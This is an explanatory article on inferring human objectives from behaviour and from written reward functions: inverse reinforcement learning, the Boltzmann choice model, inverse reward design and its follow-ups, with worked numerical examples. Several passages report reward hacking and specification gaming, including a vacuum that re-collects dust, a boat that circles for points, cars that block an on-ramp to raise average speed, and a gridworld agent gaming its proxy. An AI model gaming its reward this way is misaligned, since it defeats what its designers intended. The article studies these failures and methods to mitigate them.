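# Inferring human objectives from choices using counterfactual models of the human

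## What does it mean to infer an objective from a choice?

Inferring an objective from a choice means working out what a person wants from what they do. People routinely do this with one another, and a machine meant to serve someone can do it too, using records of driving, corrections to a robot's movements, or votes for the better of two chatbot answers. Machine learning researchers call the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. It is closely related to the theory of revealed preference in economics and to inverse planning in cognitive science.

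A choice is evidence for one objective over another only if a person with the other objective would have been less likely to make it. To use the choice, the machine has to predict what counterfactual versions of the person, each with a different objective, would have done, and compare those predictions with what the real person did. Nobody observes these other versions, so the predictions come from a *model of the person*, which is an assumption about how someone with a given objective would choose. If that assumption is wrong, the machine may infer the wrong objective.

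Suppose a walker can take either a short, muddy path home or a long, dry one, and takes the muddy one. The walker may be in a hurry. Or perhaps the walker cares about clean shoes but took a wrong turn or didn't know about the mud. The mathematics below quantifies these possibilities.

### Objectives, policies and Markov decision processes

An *objective*, or reward function, is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is for the person. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation ("at the fork, go left"). A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as the walk home on one evening. A machine usually sees a few trajectories and never the whole policy, which also covers forks the walker has not reached.

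The usual way to combine these pieces is a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of someone who acts step by step in an uncertain world. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the walker, the state is a position on the map, the actions are steps in various directions, and the reward might be a small penalty for each minute of walking.

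A policy π then has a value, which is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect from its starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value under a given reward function R. In the inverse problem, we are given the behaviour and look for the R that would account for it. Single steps rarely carry their own reward, so it helps to define the *action-value* Q*(s, a), the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The first step into the mud, for example, is unpleasant and makes sense only because of where it leads.

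The framework can describe very different tasks. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies it to golf. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, the action is the choice of club and shot, and every stroke has a cost of 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies it to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the transition appends it to the text. All of these are known exactly, but the reward is not, because there is no formula for a helpful answer, so developers have to get it from data about people.

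### Bayes' rule for objectives

Before the walker does anything, the machine holds a *prior*: a probability for each objective the walker might have. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the machine's probabilities after it has seen the choice:

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid \text{objective}) \times P(\text{objective})$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all candidate objectives makes the results add up to one.

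The likelihood, P(choice | objective), is the probability that a person with a given objective would have made the observed choice. The machine needs this probability for every objective it considers. At most one of those objectives belongs to the real person, so the other probabilities are counterfactual claims about what hypothetical people with different objectives would have chosen. More data does not remove the need for these claims, since each new observation enters the calculation through the same likelihood. Every method that uses Bayes' rule to learn objectives from behaviour relies on them.

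In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a probability distribution over reward functions from behaviour. Earlier work had looked for one reward function, but they objected that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single answer. In their four-state example, a reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy reasonably well. A probability distribution can represent that uncertainty.

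The model assumes that the person is trying to maximise total reward, not exploring to see what happens, and that their policy stays fixed over time. Because the policy is fixed, the likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, so evidence accumulates quickly when the choices support the same objective.

The prior can hold general knowledge about what people tend to want. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for complete ignorance, a prior concentrated around zero when most states probably don't matter to anyone, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals and the rest are on the way to them. The posterior is hard to compute because, in principle, it requires summing over every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it instead, and approximation is still the norm. *Q-based Variational Inverse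 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same equation and notes that only a few special cases have an exact solution.

### The Boltzmann model of choice

The likelihood still needs a formula. The simplest one assumes that the person always picks the best option, but then a single mistake would rule out their true objective. If a walker who wants clean shoes chose wrongly once, the "clean shoes" objective would get a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

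Most of the field therefore assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who chooses better options more often without always choosing the best. If C is the *choice set*, the options among which the person chose, then

$$P(c \mid R, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

For choices made step by step, the action-value Q* takes the place of R. With only two options, a and b, the formula shrinks to

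$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{e^{\beta R(a)} + e^{\beta R(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(a) - R(b))}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 as a way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. The same formula underlies chess ratings and the reward models that developers train on people's votes between chatbot answers. It depends only on the difference between the two values, so adding ten points to both options doesn't change the result.

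The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person becomes a perfect optimiser (*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). At that limit, each choice becomes an inequality instead of a probability, requiring the chosen option to score at least as high as whatever the person passed over (Larian, Lin and colleagues, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, 2026).

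β combines everything that keeps a person from choosing the best option into a single number, so it doesn't show why they chose badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the formula is not a model of learning or exploration. Someone still finding out which path is muddy makes fewer errors with experience, while a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed β keeps making them at the same rate.

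### The walker, with numbers

The walker may have one of two objectives. Under "save time", the muddy path has value 2 and the dry path has value 0. Under "clean shoes", the muddy path has value 0 and the dry path has value 1. The machine starts with even odds between the two objectives and then observes the walker take the muddy path.

| | Value of muddy path | Value of dry path | Chance of choosing mud, β = 1 | Chance of choosing mud, β = 3 |
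|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Save time" | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| "Clean shoes" | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Posterior on "save time" | | | 0.77 | 0.95 |

With β = 1, a person who wants to save time takes the muddy path with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A person who wants clean shoes takes it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior on "save time" is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

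With β = 3, the same choice by the same walker gives a posterior of about 0.95. The only difference is that the machine assumes a more careful walker, who would step into the mud by mistake less often, so the step is stronger evidence of the walker's objective. At β = 0, the posterior would stay at 0.5 whatever the walker did.

The prior matters just as much. If the machine had begun with a probability of only 0.2 on "save time", because most people in the village are fussy about their shoes, the muddy walk would raise it to 0.45 (at β = 1), and "clean shoes" would still be more likely. Starting from even odds, two muddy walks in a row raise the probability of "save time" to 0.91. If the walker then takes the dry path on the third evening, the probability drops to 0.64. A model that assumes a perfectly rational walker would fail at that point, because neither objective could have produced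 all three walks.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function, weighted by the posterior. With a posterior of 0.77 for "save time", the muddy path averages 0.77 × 2, or about 1.5, and the dry path 0.23 × 1, or about 0.2, so a machine planning tomorrow's route picks the muddy path. It would have picked that path anyway, since even odds already give averages of 1 and 0.5. Only a walk on the dry path would have changed the plan, by cutting the probability of "save time" to 0.14. The averaging also assumes that a 2 under one objective and a 1 under the other are on the same scale, which the walk home can't test by itself.

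### Three things to vary

So far, the calculation has changed only the walker's objective. A *counterfactual model of the person* can also differ from the real person in the options they have and how they choose among them, and the conclusion depends on both.

The inference depends on which options the machine assumes the person had. If a fallen tree had blocked the dry path, both kinds of walker would have gone through the mud, so the two likelihoods would be equal and the machine would learn nothing from the choice. If the map instead showed two equally long dry paths, a person who wants clean shoes would have two good ways to avoid the mud. Under the Boltzmann formula, the chance of a muddy walk under that objective would fall from 0.27 to 0.16, and the posterior on "save time" would rise from 0.77 to 0.84. It is very doubtful that a second identical path should count as further evidence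 about the walker, but the machine still has to commit to some list of options.

People seem to reason quite naturally about options that someone didn't take. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C, and asked which goal the dot was heading for. A wall stood in the way, solid in some versions and with a gap in others. When the dot went around the solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because a dot heading for B would have gone straight through the gap.

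Their best model, which applied Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann-rational agent whose goal could change along the way, correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The two agree on most trials, so the better evidence comes from the few trials built to separate them. In those trials, the dot had gone around the wall despite the gap, and its latest moves pointed equally towards A and B. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the best model predicted, while the crude rule rated them about equally likely. These results are evidence about how people *interpret* behaviour. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the study does not show whether real people choose as the Boltzmann formula predicts.

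The way of deciding is the hardest to determine, because different ways of deciding can leave the same footprints in the mud. Suppose the walker did not know that the short path was muddy. A walker who wants clean shoes would then have had no reason to prefer either path and would have taken each with probability 0.5, so the posterior on "save time" is 0.64 instead of 0.77. Or suppose the walker was on the phone and followed the usual route out of habit. Then the objective played no part in the choice, and the machine should leave the probability of "save time" at 0.5.

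A wrong assumption about one of these things can also distort what the machine infers about another. The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tried allowed the dot only one fixed goal. It fitted the participants' judgments best with β = 0.5, which describes a very noisy agent, because it could explain a detour only as noise. Once the model allowed the goal to change, the best fit was β = 2. So a low β may mean that the person is careless, or that the machine's list of possible objectives omits the person's actual objective.

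### Where the idea comes from

Economists inferred preferences from choices before machine learning researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers through their purchases alone. If a shopper buys A when B was also affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for A, and a consistent shopper will buy B only when A is unaffordable. Samuelson hoped to free the subject "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as Isaac quotes him in lecture notes on consumer theory. Machine learning researchers have nearly the opposite aim, since they use choices to recover the utility function. The two lines of work have since converged, and the 2025 monograph *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* treats them as one subject. Both also face an old worry that choices may not reflect what people want, since a smoker who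 longs to quit still buys cigarettes.

The machine-learning version of this problem dates from 1998, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied the first algorithms and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that separate the person's action from the next best one by a wide margin and, other things equal, keep the rewards small, as Alexander (2018) explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, for a person whose policy is optimal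 and fully known, this procedure gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a particular prior, one that expects most rewards to be near zero.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) put the idea to practical use in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was driving, where any driver can show how to trade speed against distance from other cars, but hardly anyone could write the trade-off down. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be inferred. The best-known early success was with a remote-controlled helicopter. According to Arora and Doshi, the learner inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and ordinary reinforcement learning then used those preferences to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

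Cognitive scientists arrived at the same equations while trying to explain how people infer goals from one another's movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that observers have a rough model of rational planning and invert it to work out which goal would explain the movements they see. One attraction of the proposal was that an observer who has inferred a goal can predict what the agent will do in a new situation, or when obstacles move.

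### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A machine could imitate the person without inferring an objective. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to take the action the person took in each recorded situation. It needs no prior over objectives and no theory of how people decide. It may be enough when the machine will face the same situations as the person and the person handles them well.

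A policy copied from the walker can fail when the situation changes. If the village builds a footbridge that is dry and shorter than the muddy path, the copied policy has no entry for it. "Save time" and "clean shoes" both rank the bridge at or near the top, so a machine that has narrowed the walker's objective to these two can choose the bridge without determining which one is right. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as valid as before.

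That argument is about the *right* reward function, but a machine has only an inferred one. Larian and colleagues report that objectives learned from demonstrations in a single environment often fail in a new one, because the demonstrations mix what the person wants with what that environment happened to make easy. We can learn little about the walker's taste for hills from evenings spent in a flat village. They propose collecting evidence in several environments that work differently, which takes more effort but varies the conditions whose influence would otherwise stay hidden.

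Another, more ambitious reason to infer objectives is to outperform the person. Shah (2018) points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation can at best match the person, while a machine that has learned what the person cares about might pursue it better than the person can. For example, a chess pupil who understands that the goal is checkmate can surpass a mediocre teacher, which is impossible by copying the teacher's every move. But to outperform the person, the machine has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, and the record of behaviour doesn't show this. The Boltzmann model fills the gap by assuming that the person always aims at the objective and that every shortfall is due to noise of a fixed size.

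## How does a written reward function become evidence of what its designer wanted?

A designer who programs a robot usually writes down a reward function for it to maximise. That function may not fully capture what the designer wants, because designers forget things and test their work in only a few situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written function as a choice, like the walker's choice of path, and infer the objective behind it. The paper calls the written function a *proxy reward* to distinguish it from the true objective.

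The running example is a robot crossing open ground to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a proxy that rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, the proxy's value there is arbitrary because the designer never chose one, and the robot may drive straight into it. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure, where the proxy leaves out something that matters, a *negative side effect*. They use *reward hacking* for cases where a machine collects reward in a way that defeats the purpose, such as a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again, or a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes.

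### The designer's problem, run backwards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the *reward design problem*, which the computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues had defined in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true objective, which the designer knows but can't easily write down;
- the training environment, meaning the world in which the designer expects the robot to work;
- the set of proxies that the designer could write;
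- an agent model, which gives the behaviour the designer expects from the robot for each proxy.

The designer looks for a proxy reward function that makes the robot behave well in the training environment, as judged by the true objective. Singh and colleagues studied limited robots, which may do better with a reward function other than the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the designer as limited. In *inverse reward design*, the machine is given the proxy, the training environment, the set of possible proxies and the agent model, and has to infer the true objective.

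The inference assumes that the better a proxy's behaviour in the training environment scores on the true objective, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. This assumption covers only the training environment, so the proxy may give the wrong reward for things the designer never pictured, such as lava.

To turn this into a formula, describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. An objective is then a list of weights w, one per feature, and the value of a trajectory is the weighted sum w<sup>⊤</sup>φ(ξ). Write w̃ for the proxy's weights and φ̃ for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes the proxy w̃ is

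$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi(\tilde w')}\, d\tilde w'$$

where φ(w̃′) stands for the features that some other proxy w̃′ would have produced. This is the Boltzmann formula again. The choice set now consists of proxies, and each proxy is worth as much as the behaviour it leads to. The rationality coefficient β measures how good the machine takes the designer to be at writing rewards.

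The numerator now depends on the proxy's weights only through the behaviour φ̃ that they produce in training. So if two proxies lead to the same behaviour there, the machine learns exactly the same thing from either of them. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over w gives the posterior, as before.

### Summing over the rewards nobody wrote

The normaliser Z̃(w) is the counterfactual part of the formula. It adds up how well each proxy the designer could have written would have done under the candidate objective w. A proxy is strong evidence for an objective only if most of the alternatives would have served that objective worse.

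A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), mistakenly objected that the integral in Z̃(w) should run over true objectives. Bayes' rule does need a sum over true objectives to make the posterior add up to one, but methods that sample from the posterior can ignore that sum because it is the same for every candidate. They can't ignore Z̃(w), which varies between candidates. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors explained this.

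Statisticians call such a problem *doubly intractable* because it has a second intractable sum inside the first. The inner sum here takes especially heavy computation, since the machine must solve a planning problem for each term to find out what the robot would do under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways around this difficulty.

One is to draw a random sample of N proxies and add up only those:

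$$\hat Z(w) = e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi_w} + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi_i}$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> holds the features of the robot's behaviour when it optimises the i-th sampled proxy, and φ<sub>w</sub> holds the features of its behaviour when it optimises the candidate w. In their experiments, adding the candidate's own term helped. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests that this is because the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour can score higher under w than the behaviour that optimises w.

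The paper's equation 3 contains a misprint. One version gives the first term as w<sup>⊤</sup>φ<sub>w</sub>, with no exponential, so a candidate under which even the best behaviour has a negative value could end up with a negative probability. The version in the conference proceedings includes the exponential but omits β, which puts the first term on a different scale from the rest unless β is 1. The thesis has the form shown above.

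The other approximation replaces the proxies the designer could have written with the trajectories the robot could have followed:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int e^{w^\top \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

With this normaliser, the calculation becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The machine computes how the robot would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. A higher β represents more trust in the designer. Replacing the proxy with demonstrations is fairly natural, because on this view a proxy is only an indirect way of specifying which behaviour is good in training.

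### "Some of the apples are red"

Linguists study the same kind of inference in *pragmatics*, the interpretation of an utterance based on what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Bayesian models of pragmatics start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses words that would give this listener the right idea, and the real listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this model to reward design. The designer is the speaker, and writes a proxy reward function for a literal listener, a robot that will maximise it as written. The machine should act as the real listener and work backwards from the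 proxy to what the designer wanted.

The comparison also shows when an omission is informative. If the training environment is full of grass and the proxy has no penalty for it, the designer probably doesn't mind grass, because a designer who did would have seen the robot trample it and added a penalty. The missing penalty for lava is not evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava, because including one would not have changed anything the designer saw.

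### A worked example with lava

Suppose the designer tests the robot on a field with a strip of grass, which the robot can cross or go around. Under the objective "protect the grass", going around has value 2 and crossing has value 0. Under "be quick", going around has value 0 and crossing has value 1. The designer could have written any of three proxy reward functions, two that send the robot across the grass and one that sends it around, and chose the one that sends it around.

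With β = 1, a designer who wants to protect the grass writes that proxy with probability e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79. A designer who wants speed writes it with probability 1/(1 + 2e), or about 0.16. If the machine starts from even odds, observing the proxy raises its probability that the designer wants to protect the grass to 0.84.

Now let each objective come in three versions, in which a cell of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely beforehand. The field has no lava, so all three versions of "protect the grass" have the same likelihood, 0.79, and all three versions of "be quick" have 0.16. The posterior, rounded, is:

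| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the grass | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Be quick | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The machine has learned about grass but not about lava, so its probabilities about lava are still those of the prior. The main benefit of inverse reward design is that it separates the parts of the proxy that the designer's testing supports from the parts that are accidental.

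The robot still has to decide what to do. Suppose a shortcut over one cell of lava would save two steps, worth 1 each. A planner that averages over the posterior gives lava a value of (−10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 0, so it takes the shortcut to save the two steps. Planning for the average objective ignores how widely the possible objectives differ. A worst-case planner judges each route by the objective least favourable to it. The shortcut then scores −10 + 2 = −8 relative to going around, so the robot goes around.

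Preferring the worst case is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof that acting on the average objective gives the smallest expected loss. The proof assumes the prior is correct, and here the prior on lava is a guess. With a prior probability of one half on −10 and a quarter on each of the other values, lava would average −2.5, and the averaging planner would go around too. One of the NIPS reviewers asked what to do about the prior and thought there could be no universal answer. A worst-case planner avoids this problem by assuming the worst of whatever the prior leaves possible.

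### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample objectives from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case score across them. Comparing raw scores this way can go badly wrong, because each objective's zero point is arbitrary.

Suppose one objective gives route X a value of 1 and route Y a value of 0, and a second objective reverses these values. Adding ten points to both routes under one objective doesn't change what a person with that objective would do. But the arbitrary choice of which objective gets the points determines the route taken by a planner that picks the route with the highest minimum score across the objectives. If the points go to the objective that favours Y, the lowest scores are 1 for X and 0 for Y, so the planner takes X. If they go to the objective that favours X, the planner takes Y.

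The inference can't settle where zero lies, because the posterior stays the same when every trajectory in the training environment gains the same features. So the planner has to subtract a reference value c<sub>i</sub> from each sampled objective w<sub>i</sub> before comparing them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\ \left( w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i \right)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first sets the value of the starting position to zero, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes it fall back on something like that behaviour. The third scores each trajectory relative to the others available under the same objective. The training reference worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and a familiar kind of route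 was usually available. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared taking the worst case once for the whole trajectory with taking it separately at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since the worst-case objective can change from one cell to the next, but it was substantially more robust. They think sampling explains the difference. Judging a whole trajectory correctly requires a single sampled objective that assigns pessimistic rewards to every type of terrain, and a small sample may not include one.

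### Lavaland

The method was tested in *Lavaland*, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with the share for a robot that maximised the proxy literally.

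The experiment had four conditions. In the side-effects condition, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had never had a reason to set the weight on lava. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. In the test, one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass, so a robot that relied on the first sensor would head for the lava.

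The remaining two conditions were harder because no feature stood for lava. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observations condition, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers from 1,000 example cells. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and assigned the rewards to the labels.

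The robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning touched lava less often than the literal robot in both of the simpler conditions. The result was similar with raw observations, which is more impressive because the robot had no category for lava. Many linear rewards fitted the designer's training behaviour equally well, and some of them penalised cells that looked like lava, so the worst-case planner tended to avoid those cells.

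Every method did worse with classifier features. A classifier that has only three labels must give lava one of them, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell on the map as the target, which draws the literal robot towards it. Inference also got worse, because the proxy was no longer linear in the 50 numbers, as it had been with raw observations. It was linear in the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers, so the machine had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

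These results show that the idea works in the kind of case it was designed for. They are weak evidence about real designers, because no person wrote a reward function in any of the four conditions. In the two simpler conditions, the experimenters picked the proxy at random. They had also chosen their planner by comparing variants on those two conditions, which may make its results there look better than they should. One of the NIPS reviewers called the environments toys and asked for a test of the method on a real-world problem, with rewards from a human.

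Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. The method relies on linear rewards, and it can't do well if none of the candidates is close to the true objective. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. The error model assumes the designer's mistakes are random and independent, although real designers may repeat the same mistake. The machine also has to solve planning problems throughout the inference, which limits the method to small worlds. They expected the most useful next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

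### Asking the designer for more

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. After some tuning, the program picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop. The designer stops there, having forgotten about overnight flights because the program never picked one by mistake. Inverse reward design shows only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, not that the designer dislikes overnight flights.

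So the machine offers the designer a choice between two reward functions, neither of which would buy the best flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The designer prefers the second result, and the machine learns something about overnight flights that the finished proxy could never have revealed. In principle, a series of such comparisons can rank all the proxies, whereas the original method finds only the top one. The comparisons also make the normaliser easier to compute, since the designer chooses from only a few proxies and the sum has one term for each.

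The machine picks the query Q that should tell it most about the true objective r, which it measures by the *expected information gain*:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r]\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favors questions whose answers the machine can't predict, and subtracting the second penalizes questions the designer would also find hard to answer. Mindermann and colleagues tried queries that offer a small set of complete reward functions, as well as queries in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the machine fixes the rest.

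In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, small queries led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions, even when the machine chose the questions at random. Choosing them by information gain helped considerably more. But the designers were simulated, and their answers followed the same Boltzmann formula that the machine assumed, with the same β of 0.5. A real designer won't match the machine's assumptions so closely. The questions also don't solve the lava problem, because they concern behaviour in the training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't infer a weight for a feature that never appears there.

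One remedy is to change the environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the machine search for environments where the current proxy might lead to high *regret*, meaning a large loss of value compared with the best behaviour. The machine shows these environments to the designer, who can then revise the proxy. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found did produce undesirable behaviour. But the method needs a realistic distribution of environments to search, so somebody still has to supply a generator that can produce hazards such as lava. It is also not guaranteed to find the cases that matter.

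Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, instead made the designer's job easier. Designers normally tune one reward function until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate proxy w̃<sub>i</sub> for each environment M<sub>i</sub>. The machine treats each as independent evidence of the same objective and multiplies the likelihoods:

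$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

This time real people wrote the rewards, by setting sliders. Thirty online participants did so for a grid world, and sixty for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants hadn't seen. The grid-world study also tested inverse reward design itself on rewards that people had written. This meets half of the NIPS reviewer's request, though the world was still a toy. Regret fell when the machine treated a person's joint proxy as evidence instead of maximising it literally, but separate proxies still did better.

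The advantage of separate proxies depends on how the problem is divided. With five types of terrain in all, separate proxies helped most when each map contained three or four of them. When every map had all five, participants had to consider every type at once even with separate proxies, and when each had only two, the trade-offs were trivial with either method. Separate proxies saved time with five maps but not significantly with three, seven or nine. Ratner and colleagues also found that maps on which few reward functions give the right path are harder for the designer and more informative for the machine. Similarly, if almost any weight on lava would give the right path on a map, the machine can learn almost nothing about that weight from the map.

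The experimenters showed participants the path the robot should take, so that everyone would have the same goal. This is a major limitation, because the studies measure how well people can translate a known goal into numbers but not how well they notice what they have left out of the goal itself.

### When the proxy fails in training too

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works reasonably well where the designer tested it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study proxies that violate this assumption. In one of their test problems, the proxy rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for a high average speed on a motorway, and the policy that maximises it has the cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. A machine that took this behaviour as roughly what the designer wanted would infer the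 wrong objective.

One method treats the written reward function as a proxy and learns a correction g to add to it. A person compares trajectories from a policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human drivers. The machine fits g to those comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats the cycle. Two penalties keep the correction small. The first pushes g toward zero on pairs of trajectories that the proxy already ranked as the person did. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and pushes g toward zero on the trajectory the person preferred, so that the correction lowers the reward of the other one. The reasoning is that proxies mostly go wrong by rewarding something too much.

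Across four problems (motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gardening world), the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative, including rewards learned from comparisons alone, within the number of comparisons allowed. A simulated person with the true objective supplied the comparisons, so the results don't reflect human inconsistency. The repaired rewards were also still proxies for the true objective, and in the insulin problem, performance got worse again after long enough training on the repaired reward.

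Two papers from 2026 build caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against all reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This resembles worst-case planning, but the set of reward functions comes from an assumed correlation rather than from what the designer saw in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens the training signal wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

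In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a proxy reward found two ways to game it. The paper proves an exact equation between the proxy reward, the true reward and an added cost signal, so a hard limit on the cost guarantees a minimum of true performance in this one small world. But the experimenters knew what the cost signal should measure because they had built the gap between proxy and objective themselves. A designer who forgot about lava wouldn't know to include it in the cost signal.

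With language models, the inference can also start from the trained system. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after training on human feedback. It fits a reward function that can tell the trained model's answer apart from a set of the earlier model's answers, to reconstruct what the training in effect rewarded. Developers can then compare this reconstruction with what they meant to reward. The reconstruction is only a hypothesis because, as the paper acknowledges, more than one reward function can explain the same change in behaviour.

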